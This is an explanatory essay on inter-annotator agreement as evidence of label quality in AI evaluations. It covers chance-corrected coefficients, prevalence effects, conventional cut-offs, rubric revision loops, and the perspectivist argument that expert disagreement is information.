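# Inter-annotator agreement as a measure of quality for AI evaluation labels

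## What rater agreement measures

Inter-annotator agreement is the degree to which different raters give the same items the same labels. In AI evaluation the items are usually a model's outputs, the raters are people or other models, and the labels are judgements such as pass or fail, safe or unsafe, or a score out of five. Research teams report agreement as evidence that their labels are good, and they rely on it most when they have nothing else to check the labels against.

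Two qualified raters can understand a reply correctly and still label it differently. In a hypothetical case, a user tells a chatbot that they take lisinopril for high blood pressure and asks whether they can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. The chatbot replies that a few days of ibuprofen is fine for most people, that longer use can raise blood pressure and strain the kidneys, and that a pharmacist can advise on anything beyond a week. Two physicians label the reply. One marks it safe because every statement in it is true and it warns about longer use. The other marks it unsafe because the chatbot never asked whether the user has kidney disease or also takes a diuretic, and even a short course can harm such a user.

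The evaluation has no stored answer that shows which of the two physicians is right. A mathematics benchmark can store the correct number and a coding benchmark can run tests, but medical advice, summaries, refusals and tone rarely have an answer key. Many different replies would be acceptable, and the judgement of people like these physicians is often the best standard available. So the team writes a rubric, the criteria and instructions that raters apply, and collects labels from several raters. It then combines those labels, often by majority vote, into a gold label, the single label that the evaluation treats as correct. When two physicians disagree, there is no majority, and the team would probably bring in a third.

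Reliability is how consistently a measurement gives the same result when repeated, and validity is how well it captures what it is meant to capture. Labels can easily be reliable without being valid. If a rubric told raters to mark a reply safe whenever it contained the word "pharmacist", the raters would agree almost perfectly, but their labels would be a poor guide to safety.

Agreement between raters is evidence of reliability. Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, distinguishes stability (one rater gives the same labels on a second pass), replicability (different raters with the same instructions give the same labels) and accuracy (the labels match a trusted standard). Accuracy is the strongest evidence of the three, but a trusted standard rarely exists, and where one does, there is little reason to collect the labels. Researchers therefore usually use agreement statistics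 to estimate replicability instead.

Replicability is usually said to matter because validity depends on it. In *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, Artstein and Poesio (2008) reason that if raters are inconsistent, either some of them are wrong or the labelling scheme does not suit the data, so labels must be reliable before they can be shown to be valid. They add that agreement does not prove validity, since two witnesses can share a prejudice and both be wrong. How closely agreement tracks accuracy in practice is an empirical question.

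Even the modest inference from agreement to replicability holds only if the raters work independently, using only the same written instructions, and other people with similar backgrounds could replace them. Krippendorff warns that choosing close acquaintances as raters, letting them discuss unclear cases, or settling doubts by consensus raises the measured agreement but makes it worthless as evidence that anyone else could reproduce the labels.

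### Correcting for chance

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of items on which two raters gave the same label, but this includes matches that happen by chance. Two raters who choose at random between two equally likely labels match on half the items on average, and with four labels they match on a quarter. Carletta (1996), in *Assessing agreement on classification tasks*, works through a case closer to safety evaluation. If both raters choose at random between two labels but use one of them 95% of the time, they match on 90.5% of items on average (0.95² + 0.05²).

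The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction in 1960, the coefficient kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement, and $P_e$ is the agreement expected if each rater used each label at their own overall rate but assigned labels without regard to the items. The numerator is the agreement the raters achieved beyond chance, and the denominator is the most they could have achieved beyond chance. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect, 0 when it is at chance level, and negative when it is below chance.

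Suppose two raters answer a yes-or-no question about 100 outputs. Both say yes to 45 and both say no to 45. They disagree on the other 10, with each rater saying yes to five. Observed agreement is 0.90. Each rater said yes half the time, so expected agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80.

Now the same raters screen 100 mostly harmless outputs for safety. They agree that 5 are unsafe and 85 are safe, and they again disagree on 10, with each rater marking 5 of those unsafe. Observed agreement is still 0.90. But each rater has marked 10 outputs unsafe and 90 safe, so expected agreement is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, and kappa is 0.08 / 0.18 = 0.44.

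The raters disagreed exactly as often in the second case as in the first. The difference comes entirely from prevalence, the share of each label in the data. When nine outputs in ten are safe, we would expect the raters to match on 82 out of 100 by chance. That leaves only 18 possible matches beyond chance to show that the raters are tracking anything, and they achieved 8 of them.

Artstein and Poesio explain that when one label is rare and both raters use it equally often, kappa is close to the proportion of one rater's rare labels that the other rater confirmed. In the safety case, the first rater marked 10 outputs unsafe and the second agreed on 5, a proportion of 0.5. Their exact formula subtracts a small correction (here 0.05 / 0.90), which gives the same kappa of 0.44.

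Some statisticians regard a low kappa alongside 90% agreement as a paradox and have proposed coefficients that avoid it. The S coefficient, proposed in 1954, assumes that all labels are equally likely by chance. With two labels, it equals the later prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK). Kilem Gwet's AC1 uses a different formula to estimate chance agreement. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to choosing among coefficients, describes AC1 as more stable when labels are imbalanced. The table applies all of these coefficients to the two cases above and to a third, in which the raters never agree that an output is unsafe.

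| Both unsafe (or yes) | Both safe (or no) | Split | Observed agreement | Expected (kappa) | Kappa | S / PABAK | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 45 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 85 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.905 | −0.05 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

The last row is a good reason to prefer kappa for this kind of work. Artstein and Poesio defend kappa's low values by arguing that reliability means being able to tell categories apart, and that when one label dominates, raters can reach high agreement and even high accuracy by applying it to everything. A safety evaluation is meant to find unsafe outputs, so an AC1 of 0.89 is not reassuring when the two raters never both labeled the same output unsafe.

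A low kappa on skewed data is weak evidence that the raters were careless, because the sample may contain too few rare cases to judge by. Artstein and Poesio cite Krippendorff's rule that a sample should contain enough of each label to yield at least five matches by chance. At a 10% unsafe rate, 100 outputs yield one chance match on "unsafe" on average, so meeting the rule takes about 500 outputs. A team with a kappa of 0.44 might do better to collect more unsafe outputs than to retrain its raters.

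Researchers also disagree about what "chance" should mean. Cohen's kappa bases it on each rater's own label rates, while Scott's pi pools the raters' labels into one set of rates. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, object that kappa penalizes systematic differences between raters too little, such as when one is strict and the other lenient, because these differences lower the baseline. Artstein and Poesio prefer the pooled version for measuring reproducibility, but they find that the choice seldom matters much. In their example, one rater puts 30 of 100 utterances in a category, the other puts 40 there, and they agree on 70% overall; kappa is 0.348 and pi is 0.341. Adding raters shrinks the gap further. The coefficient that Joseph Fleiss published in 1971 for larger groups of raters is an extension of Scott's pi, although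 papers often report it as "kappa".

### Ordered scales, missing labels and numerical scores

Cohen's original kappa needs exactly two raters, unordered labels and no gaps in the data. Evaluation teams often have five raters who each saw part of the data and scored it from 1 to 5. Krippendorff's alpha covers that situation. It starts from disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average disagreement between pairs of labels on the same item, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between pairs drawn from the whole pool of labels, regardless of item. The researcher decides how much each kind of disagreement counts. For unordered labels, any mismatch counts as 1. Numerical scores usually use the squared difference, so a disagreement between 1 and 5 counts sixteen times as much as one between 1 and 2. An item that some raters skipped contributes fewer pairs, and an item with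 only one label contributes none.

With two raters and unordered labels, alpha is almost the same as Scott's pi; for the safety case above it is 0.45. (James equates it with Cohen's kappa in that situation, which is roughly true when the raters use the labels at similar rates.)

An example from Hayes and Krippendorff shows how much the order of a rating scale can affect alpha. Five raters judged how 40 newspaper articles portrayed a political challenger, from "sure loser" (0) to "likely winner" (3), and supplied 159 of the 200 possible labels. Alpha was 0.76 when the calculation used the order of the scale and 0.48 when it treated the four points as unrelated categories. Most of the disagreements were only one step apart, but the second calculation counted each as a complete disagreement.

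The same labels can produce very different alphas depending on how disagreement is measured. Artstein and Poesio describe an experiment in which people marked the stretch of dialogue that a word such as "that" referred to. Measuring disagreement by the overlap between marked passages gave alphas of 0.45 to 0.55, measuring it by position in the whole dialogue gave more than 0.99, and measuring it by distance from the referring word gave 0.12 to 0.17. An alpha on anything more complicated than plain categories therefore means little unless the reader knows how disagreement was measured.

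The other common statistic for numerical scores is the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of the variance in ratings that comes from real differences between the items. The rest comes from differences between raters and from noise. James describes several versions of the ICC, and two choices between them can greatly change the result.

The intraclass correlation can either ignore a constant offset between raters or count it as disagreement. Suppose one rater scores four outputs 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a more generous rater scores them 2, 3, 4 and 5. The consistency version is 1, because both raters put the outputs in the same order with the same spacing. The absolute agreement version is 0.77, because it counts the offset. Consistency is enough if the evaluation only ranks outputs, but the offset matters if the evaluation reports an average score.

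The other choice is whether to report the reliability of a single rater or of an average over raters. Averaging cancels some of the noise, so if one rater's ICC is 0.40, the mean of five comparable raters has an ICC of about 0.77. Both figures are valid, but a paper that reports only the second can give the impression that any one rater is reliable. The ICC also has a version of the prevalence problem. If all the outputs are about equally good, the ICC will be low even when the raters' scores are close together, because the outputs have little real variance.

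Cohen's kappa suits two raters and unordered labels, and Fleiss's kappa suits a larger group in which every item gets the same number of labels. Krippendorff's alpha is a good choice when the labels have an order or some are missing. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is for scores that can be meaningfully averaged.

### Where the cut-offs came from

People invented the scales that rate an agreement score of 0.44 as bad and 0.80 as good. The most familiar scale is from Landis and Koch's *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (1977). They called kappa below 0 poor, up to 0.20 slight, up to 0.40 fair, up to 0.60 moderate, up to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. They described these divisions as "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing one example, in which two neurologists had reviewed the same patient records for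 multiple sclerosis.

Two neurologists reviewed the records of 149 patients from Winnipeg and graded the certainty of each diagnosis on a four-level scale. They chose the same grade for 43% of the patients. One classed 84 patients as certain cases, while the other classed 44 that way. Kappa for these ratings is about 0.21, which counts as "fair" agreement.

Researchers still use the labels from the 1977 scale, long after the example they were written for. *Validation of a Small Language Model for DSM-5 Substance Category Classification* (2026), which compares a language model's reading of child-welfare records with expert review, interprets kappa by that scale but also reports PABAK because of the prevalence problem.

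Language researchers mostly follow a stricter convention, which Carletta borrowed from Krippendorff's work on content analysis, the systematic coding of texts. A coefficient above 0.80 counts as good reliability, and one between 0.667 and 0.80 supports tentative conclusions. A kappa of 0.65, an ordinary result, is therefore too low for even a tentative conclusion under this convention, though the looser one calls it "substantial".

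One reason for the stricter numbers, which Carletta reports from Krippendorff, is that when two variables both rest on labels with agreement below 0.7, it is often impossible to find an association between them. She also reports his caveat that the acceptable level depends entirely on how the labels will be used. The numbers became better known than the caveat. According to Artstein and Poesio, Krippendorff had first described the 0.67 boundary as "highly tentative and cautious", and he later called even 0.800 "a pretty low standard". In their own experience, only values above 0.8 ensured labels of reasonable quality, but they doubted that a single cut-off could serve every purpose, and they knew of useful collections of labelled text that had reached only 0.7.

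So the cut-offs are conventions backed by a little practical experience. Nobody derived them from the rate of wrong labels a given study could tolerate, which users of the labels would want to know.

### How agreement became the standard report

Before the 1990s, researchers who labelled features of dialogue could publish their own interpretations with a few examples, and readers judged whether they were plausible. By the time Carletta wrote, the field had begun to ask for evidence that other people could make the same judgements, but it had no common way to provide it. She compared four ways in which published studies had measured agreement and found that their results could not be compared with one another. One study had scored each rater against the majority opinion on a yes-or-no question, which guarantees at least 50% agreement whatever the raters do. She proposed that everyone adopt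 kappa, so that results from different labelling schemes would at least be comparable.

Researchers adopted the statistic quickly but unevenly. *A Corpus-Based Investigation of Definite Description Use*, an early study of how readers classify phrases that begin with "the", cites Carletta for both the statistic and the cut-offs, though it gives the lower cut-off as 0.68, a change from her figure. Artstein and Poesio, looking back after a decade, note that some major projects still published only percentage agreement. They also report simulations by Dennis Reidsma and Carletta in which agreement coefficients were poor predictors of whether a machine-learning system could learn from the labels. Random disagreement did little harm in these simulations, but patterned disagreement did a lot because the system learned the pattern.

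In evaluation scores, random slips should tend to average out over many outputs, while a consistently strict rater should shift the score of every model they judge. A single agreement coefficient does not separate these two kinds of error.

Artstein and Poesio advised researchers to stop treating an agreement threshold as a condition of publication. They wanted researchers to report how many raters there were, whether the raters worked independently and whether they relied only on the written instructions. They also asked for the full table of who chose which label, so that readers could see whether raters disagreed on rare labels despite a good overall figure.

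James, writing for a field where language models now also serve as raters, recommends much the same but puts more weight on uncertainty. Researchers should choose a coefficient that suits the type of label, the number of raters and the gaps in the data, and report it with label prevalence, the patterns of disagreement and a confidence interval. James cites Jan-Christoph Klie and colleagues, who surveyed 591 language datasets and found that many papers report kappa-type coefficients without accounting for imbalance, sample size or the raters' expertise.

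The confidence interval around kappa matters because it can be wide. In the two worked cases, with 100 items each, the standard large-sample formula gives a 95% interval of about 0.68 to 0.92 for the kappa of 0.80 and about 0.16 to 0.73 for the kappa of 0.44. The second interval runs from "slight" to "substantial" agreement. Testing whether agreement is better than chance is a poor substitute for the interval, since almost any raters who read the instructions will agree more often than chance.

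Hayes and Krippendorff prefer to estimate the probability that the true alpha is below the level the study needs. In the newspaper example, they resampled the pairs of labels 10,000 times and got an interval of 0.71 to 0.81. The true alpha had about a 1% chance of being below 0.70 and about a 95% chance of being below 0.80, so whether the labels were good enough depended on which conventional threshold the researcher had chosen.

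A careful team can do all of this and still face the same problem as the two physicians. If its kappa is low, the rubric may be vague, the raters may be careless, the sample may contain too few unsafe outputs, or the cases may have more than one defensible answer. If its kappa is high, the raters may have found the right labels, or they may be making the same mistakes. James asks researchers to report evidence of validity alongside the coefficient, such as comparisons with an external reference, but many AI evaluations have no such reference. Researchers then have to decide what they can infer from the coefficient when nobody can check the labels.

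## The case that low agreement means the rubric has failed

One view is that a low agreement coefficient is reason enough to reject the rubric. If qualified raters follow the same written criteria and still label the same outputs differently, the criteria don't define the label clearly enough, and the team should revise them before publishing a score.

Suppose a team compares two medical chatbots that are equally good. A lenient physician labels 100 replies from one chatbot and marks 10 unsafe, and a strict physician labels 100 replies from the other and marks 20 unsafe. The team reports that the chatbots are safe 90% and 80% of the time. If the physicians had swapped chatbots, the ranking would have reversed. Labeling more replies would not help, because each physician would keep applying their own standard. Having both physicians label replies from both chatbots would make the comparison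 fair, but the scores would still depend on which two physicians the team hired, so another laboratory with its own physicians could not reproduce them.

### Why validity needs reliability

Krippendorff argues that when data are reliable, an analyst can use the instructions to work out unambiguously what kind of thing each label describes. The labels of the two physicians who disagreed about ibuprofen fail this test. "Unsafe" could mean that a reply contains a false statement or that it omits a question a careful doctor would ask, so a reader who learns that 12% of replies were labeled unsafe does not know what the chatbot did wrong.

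If each reply has one correct label, safe or unsafe, then one of two raters is wrong whenever they disagree. This means their average error rate is at least half their disagreement rate. Two raters who disagree on 30% of replies, for example, are wrong at least 15% of the time on average. Low agreement therefore rules out accurate labels from both raters. High agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, but this view doesn't require it to.

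A team can correct random mistakes by adding raters. But if half of all physicians read a criterion one way and half read it another, a larger panel will only split more evenly.

Hayes and Krippendorff argue that annotators should agree almost perfectly for their data to be trustworthy, and that the researcher has to show that the remaining unreliability is tolerable for the analysis that follows.

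### Variation between interchangeable judges

A similar argument comes from research on courts, hospitals and companies. *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an excerpt from Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's 2021 book *Noise*, compares human judgement to target shooting. A team whose shots land close together but away from the bull's-eye is biased, and a team whose shots scatter is noisy. Someone behind the target can't see the bull's-eye, and so can't tell whether a team is biased, but can still see how widely its shots scatter. Similarly, researchers without an answer key can see how much annotators disagree, but not whether their labels are biased.

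On this view, disagreement counts as error because the judges are supposed to be interchangeable. Kahneman and colleagues cite a study of US asylum cases assigned to judges at random, in which one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another admitted 88%. Random assignment makes it unlikely that differences between the applicants explain a gap that large. An applicant's chances depended heavily on which judge heard the case, much as a chatbot's score can depend on which physician reads its replies.

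Organisations often don't know how noisy their judgements are. In an interview for McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Sibony describes an investment firm that asked all its analysts to value one company from the same financial information. Any two analysts' valuations differed by 44% on average, far more than the firm's leaders had expected. Such disagreement normally stays hidden because one person makes the judgement, or several people discuss it and drift towards the boss's opinion. An evaluation team that collects one label per output likewise cannot see how much its annotators would disagree.

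Sibony divides noise into three parts: some raters are more generous than others, raters respond differently to particular cases, and the same rater varies from day to day. Kahneman and colleagues report that when software developers estimated the same task on two separate days, their figures differed by 71% on average.

For numerical scores, there is a standard formula that relates noise to total error:

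$$\text{average squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{noise}^2$$

Here bias is the average error and noise is the standard deviation of the errors. Reducing noise therefore reduces total error unless it adds bias. A rubric rewrite that makes every rater strict in the same mistaken way replaces noise with bias, but it looks like pure improvement to anyone who measures only agreement.

This argument assumes that each output has one right label. The economist John Kay, in his *Book Review* (2021) of *Noise*, describes the book's world as one of "bullseyes waiting to be hit". Sibony accepts that variability is sometimes harmless or even desirable, and defines noise as *unwanted* variability. His example is two doctors who give the same patient different diagnoses, since at least one of them must be wrong. A defender of the strict view can add that anyone who publishes a pass rate has already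 treated every output as having one right label, and so can hardly appeal to the richness of human judgement when raters disagree about that label.

### The two-expert test

Anthropic's January 2026 guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, turns this reasoning into a rule for writing evaluation tasks. It recommends tasks on which "two domain experts would independently reach the same pass/fail verdict" and which those experts could pass themselves. Tasks that fall short should be refined, according to the guide, because ambiguity in a task becomes noise in the score. Vague rubrics cause the same problem when the grader is a model.

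Some of the faults Anthropic describes had a large effect. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of technical tasks, found that a task could ask for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests looked for it in one place, so an agent could write a working script and still fail. On CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce published research results, Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42%. A researcher then found ambiguous instructions, tasks with random results that nobody could reproduce exactly, and a grader that rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". After repairs and with a less restrictive setup, the model scored 95%.

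These cases are good evidence that bad specifications distort scores, but weaker evidence that rater agreement would expose the problem. A program that rejects "96.12" will reject it every time, and two experts would probably both have accepted it. The team would have found the fault only by comparing the experts' verdict with the program's.

Anthropic does not expect the two-expert test to settle everything, and acknowledges in its advice on research agents that experts may disagree about whether a report is comprehensive. It recommends splitting that judgement into narrower checks, such as whether the sources support each claim and whether the report includes certain key facts, and often checking model graders against expert judgement.

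### Revising and remeasuring

A team that treats low agreement as a fault in the rubric works in a loop. Suppose its rubric contains the criterion "The reply is safe", and the two physicians have just disagreed about the ibuprofen reply.

1. The team pilots the criterion on a few dozen real outputs, including enough unsafe ones for the agreement figure to mean something.
2. At least two raters label the outputs alone, using only the written instructions, and note their reasons.
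3. The team computes agreement for each criterion separately. If a rubric has 40 clear criteria and 3 on which raters split, the overall coefficient will barely show the problem.
4. Somebody reads the disputed outputs alongside the raters' reasons. One physician took "safe" to mean that every statement was true. The other took it to mean that the chatbot had checked for the conditions that make ibuprofen dangerous.
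5. The team rewrites the criterion or drops it. "Safe" could become two criteria: "Makes no false statement about the drug" and "Asks whether the user has kidney disease or takes a diuretic". Both physicians would answer yes to the criterion about false statements and no to the one about questions.
6. The raters label fresh outputs under the new wording, and the team computes agreement again. New raters are better still.

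Fresh outputs matter because the physicians have now discussed the ibuprofen reply and would agree on it from memory. Krippendorff excludes this kind of consensus from reliability data. He also excludes categories that raters invent while they work, which he says researchers should use only as suggestions for improving the instructions. Fresh outputs also guard against luck, since a team that keeps whichever criteria did well in a small pilot will keep some that did well by chance.

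After step 5, the physicians agree on what the reply contains, but they may still disagree about whether the missing question makes it unacceptable. Whoever decides how many points the question is worth now makes that judgement for them.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a largely automated version of the loop into *FinProBench*, a benchmark for financial work. A language model extracted professional standards from real documents, at least 20 for each occupation, and turned them into scored criteria. The researchers aimed for two independent evaluators to give the same score at least 90% of the time, which ruled out criteria such as "the analysis is deep and thorough". An acceptable criterion might count how many of four named risk measures a report lists.

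Two evaluators, who can be human experts or differently prompted models, then use each rubric to score the same document, and their Cohen's kappa must reach 0.75. Wang and colleagues revise or remove criteria on which the evaluators disagree, and a rubric that fails can be rewritten only a limited number of times. Critics object that a team can raise agreement this way by narrowing what the rubric measures.

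In the published test, four models from different families scored work on 20 tasks. Fleiss's kappa was 0.76 and raw agreement was 89.5%, so the rubrics narrowly cleared the gate but fell just short of the design target. Each model scored the work three times and only its majority verdict counted, which probably removed some of its own inconsistency before agreement was calculated. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that no independent practitioners labelled the work. The four models read the criteria in much the same way, which is useful if models will do the grading, but financial professionals might read them differently.

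A gate like this also needs more data than one document provides. The median FinProBench rubric has 43 criteria. At the reported level of agreement, a kappa computed from 43 yes-or-no verdicts has a 95% interval of roughly 0.55 to 0.97. A rubric whose true kappa is below 0.75 could easily pass, especially if it gets several attempts.

### How well narrower criteria have worked

Figures from health advice support rewriting the rubric. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), at Google Research, built RubricsTree, a collection of more than 100 yes-or-no criteria for judging AI health assistants. One model selects the criteria relevant to a user's question, and a model judge marks each one pass or fail. Compared with an earlier automatic judge that scores replies against broad principles, RubricsTree raised the intraclass correlation from 0.291 to 0.876 and kappa from 0.431 to 0.787.

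These numbers measure how closely each automatic judge matched a panel of six human experts, so they are not evidence that narrower criteria made the experts agree more with one another. They do suggest that a model's judgments are closer to the experts' when it applies specific questions than when it applies general principles. Kappa rose for all four types of question, from 0.567 to 1.000 for questions about the user's health data and from 0.304 to 0.657 for medical explanations.

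The comparison does not isolate the effect of yes-or-no criteria, because RubricsTree also changes which criteria apply to each question and how much each one counts. Only one of the panel's six health experts was a physician. Still, Zhang and colleagues found that RubricsTree also gave more consistent scores across repeated runs in all 19 conditions they compared, which varied the judge model, its instructions, its randomness setting and the type of question. We would expect this on the strict view if vague criteria were a source of noise.

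Another result from the same work shows why raters need to label independently. The model's choice of relevant criteria matched the experts' 80.6% of the time when the experts chose from scratch, and 92.7% of the time when they reviewed and corrected the model's choices. Zhang and colleagues take the higher figure as confirmation that the method scales without losing rigour, but it could just as well mean that people tend to leave a proposed answer alone.

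The best result for agreement between human raters is from MKA, a Google DeepMind benchmark of 200 professional tasks that involve material such as blueprints, charts and medical scans. Singh, Yogin and colleagues (2026) had three domain experts grade one model's finished work on each of 50 MKA tasks. The experts worked independently, without knowing which model they were grading, and recorded a pass or fail with a written reason for every criterion. Any two experts agreed on 99.8% of verdicts, and Fleiss's kappa was 0.996.

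Prevalence does not explain this result, because about 70% of the verdicts were passes and chance alone would have produced agreement of about 58%. The study left out the criteria with the two lowest weights, which make up nearly half of the benchmark's criteria, so the result may not hold for minor formatting checks. It also removed some redundant passing checks from high-scoring work, which if anything should have made high agreement harder to reach.

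Singh and colleagues say they expected near-unanimity because the criteria are objective and factual. Each criterion states the value, tolerance or required field that the work must contain, and the rater checks whether it is there. The expert who wrote the task had already decided the right answer, and a second expert in the same occupation had reviewed it. If both experts had missed a mistake, three careful raters could still agree almost perfectly while marking correct work wrong. MKA shows that a rubric can nearly eliminate disagreement on complicated professional work, provided someone can state the answer in advance.

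The written criteria may not fully explain the experts' agreement. MKA's automatic grader matched the human verdicts 96.2% of the time, and some of its errors came from requiring exact wording where the experts accepted an equivalent. The experts seem to have filled gaps in the criteria with shared professional knowledge. Raters from outside the occupation might have agreed less.

### One policy owner

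When a judgement has no value to look up and the experts still disagree after several rewrites of the rubric, the team can appoint one person or a small group whose ruling defines the correct label. A medical lead might decide that any reply recommending ibuprofen to someone on blood-pressure medication is unsafe unless it asks about kidney disease. A physician who marks such a reply safe has then made an error, even if their medical reasoning is sound. Researchers call this prescriptive rating, in contrast to descriptive rating, which asks for the rater's own opinion.

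Anthropic's guide partly supports this arrangement. It says an evaluation suite needs clear ownership, and that the people closest to the product's requirements and users are best placed to define success.

Most evaluations lack a standard to check labels against, but a policy owner can supply one. If the owner labels a sample of outputs, the team can measure how often each rater matches the owner, which is accuracy in Krippendorff's sense. If raters agree with one another but not with the owner, they probably share a reading of the rubric that the owner did not intend. If they match neither the owner nor one another, they probably cannot find a clear rule in the rubric.

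The evaluation now measures only whether replies comply with one organisation's policy, so a reader who rejects the policy has little reason to care about the score. The owner's rulings can also be inconsistent. Kahneman and colleagues note that even fingerprint examiners sometimes reach a different decision when they see the same print again. A careful team would have the owner relabel some outputs after a few weeks, without access to the earlier rulings, before treating those rulings as the standard.

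### What the view concedes

Low agreement does not show which part of the process is at fault. Krippendorff's list of causes includes differences in the raters' qualifications, unusual prejudices, and ambiguous or inappropriate instructions. Kahneman and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their example of people shooting at a target. A bent gunsight could plausibly explain why every shot lands low and to the left, but of the shooters whose shots scatter, they write, "We do not know why they are so noisy."

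The pattern of disagreement can help explain why agreement is low. Suppose two physicians label 100 replies and disagree on 14. If one physician marked 12 of those unsafe and the other marked only 2, they probably have the same concern but differ in how strictly they apply it, and a clearer threshold might help. If each marked 7 of them unsafe, neither is stricter overall, so the team should look instead for an undefined term, careless labelling, or replies that the physicians lacked the knowledge to judge.

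It also helps to have the physicians label the same items again. If they contradict their own earlier labels about as often as they contradict each other, the cause is more likely to be haste or borderline cases than a consistent difference in how they read the rubric. If each physician is consistent, the team should ask them to explain the disputed labels. Sometimes the explanations will show that they understood a word differently, and rewriting it will fix the problem. In other cases, both will have understood the criterion and applied it carefully but will still disagree about the medicine.

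## The case that expert disagreement is information

Perspectivism is the view that researchers should keep legitimate differences between raters in the data and in the evaluation, instead of reducing them to one gold label. If two physicians understand a criterion, apply it carefully and still disagree about the medicine, the strict view allows the team either to rewrite the criterion again or to appoint someone to decide. Perspectivists would have the team record the disagreement first, because a reader of the evaluation may want to know that qualified doctors disagree about whether the ibuprofen reply is safe.

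### The attack on one true label

Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, came to see disagreement as information while building software that extracts medical facts from text. They asked people which relation a sentence expressed between two highlighted terms. One sentence described patients with severe kidney failure who showed signs of fibrosis after receiving gadolinium agents, which doctors use in scans. Some raters chose "cause" and others chose "side effect". The definitions were already precise. A cause is sufficient for its effect, while a side effect is something that may arise from a drug. But the sentence doesn't contain enough information to determine which applies, and Aroyo and Welty report that most experts could not tell either.

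They doubt that longer guidelines solve this problem. In their experience, more precise guidelines remove disagreement only by making raters choose labels they may not believe. One set of guidelines from 2002, which took over a year to write, required raters to treat geographic relations as static. Under that rule, the sentence that Monica Lewinsky "came here to get away from the chaos in the nation's capital" places her in the capital, although on one clear reading she has left it. Raters who follow the rule will therefore agree on a label that is wrong under that reading.

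Aroyo and Welty trace disagreement to three sources: the item, the categories in the guidelines, and the rater. All three could have contributed in the ibuprofen case. The user never said whether their kidneys were healthy, the rubric didn't define "safe", and one physician may be more cautious than the other. Two labels on one reply aren't enough to separate these sources, but a team can separate them by having many raters label many items. If raters split on one item and agree on most others, the item is probably unclear. If they keep confusing the same two labels, the labels probably overlap. If one rater disagrees with everyone else on every item, the most likely source is that rater.

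Treating disagreement as information takes a lot of raters. In Aroyo and Welty's experiments, the pattern of answers stabilized at about 15 raters per sentence. All 13 marks on one sentence went to the same relation, while 12 marks on another were spread over five options, with no more than four on any one. Aroyo and Welty used this spread to weight the sentences, so that errors on unclear sentences counted less against software than errors on clear ones.

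They write that outside mathematics "truth is entirely relative", but they also report accuracy scores of 81% for the crowd and 79% for medical experts, which only make sense if some labels are right. They also explain that the experts tended to mark a relation because they knew it to be true, even when the sentence did not express it.

### Weak and strong perspectivism

Aroyo and Welty wrote mainly about data for training and testing software. By 2021, researchers were publishing more datasets with several labels per item and had methods for training models on the disagreement. Basile, Fell and colleagues (2021), in *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation*, argued that the next step was to account for disagreement when scoring models too. Plank (2022) called the phenomenon "human label variation", which is now its usual name. Unlike "disagreement", which suggests that somebody must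 be mistaken, the term leaves open that several labels are plausible. Plank accepts that mistakes also happen, and lists slips of attention among the sources of variation.

*Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Cabitza, Campagner and Basile, 2023) distinguishes weak and strong versions of the view. A weak perspectivist collects labels from many raters, or has them discuss the item, but then settles on one label. A strong perspectivist keeps all the labels through training and benchmarking. Any team that takes a majority vote of three raters is a weak perspectivist by this definition, so the dispute with the strict view is mostly about the strong version.

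Cabitza and colleagues support the strong version with a study in which 13 radiologists diagnosed 427 images. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.76, but no radiologist matched the majority on more than 89% of the images. They conclude that the majority label represented everyone poorly, or at best represented very few. That seems too strong, because a radiologist who shared the majority's standards but made a mistake on one image in nine would produce the same figure. Their other example, a study of emotion recognition, is better evidence. Raters matched the majority less than half the time on average, which makes it hard to describe the majority label as the group's opinion.

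### What a majority vote removes

The argument against majority labels starts from the claim that competent raters can have reasons to disagree. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data labelling, describes a study of tweets from vulnerable communities in Chicago. Community members marked more posts as aggressive than student raters did because they wanted to protect their neighbourhoods. The students lacked the community's experience and had less at stake, but they were not careless.

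A majority vote discards the minority labels and the reasons for them. If two students choose "not aggressive" and outvote one community member, that becomes the gold label, and the dataset's users can't see that the person who knew the neighbourhood disagreed.

Majority voting discards some groups' readings more often than others, because a group that is small in the pool of raters will usually lose the vote. If 20% of raters belong to a community that reads a certain phrase as a threat, nobody else reads it that way, and a team draws three raters at random for each item, the community's reading wins about 10% of the time. With five raters it wins about 6% of the time, and with eleven about 1%. Adding raters is the standard way to reduce random error, but here it makes the minority's reading even less likely to win. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024)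 cites evidence that, in practice, majority labels agree disproportionately often with white raters.

Scoring a model on the remaining labels therefore measures how well it matches the larger group. If the model marks the phrase as a threat, as every member of the affected community would, the evaluation counts that as an error.

The case against majority voting mixes two different complaints. One is that the minority knows better, for example because they have local knowledge, so there is a right answer and the majority got it wrong. The other is that neither side is wrong, so no single label could be right. Majority voting is a bad procedure in both cases, but only the second complaint is an argument against using a single label.

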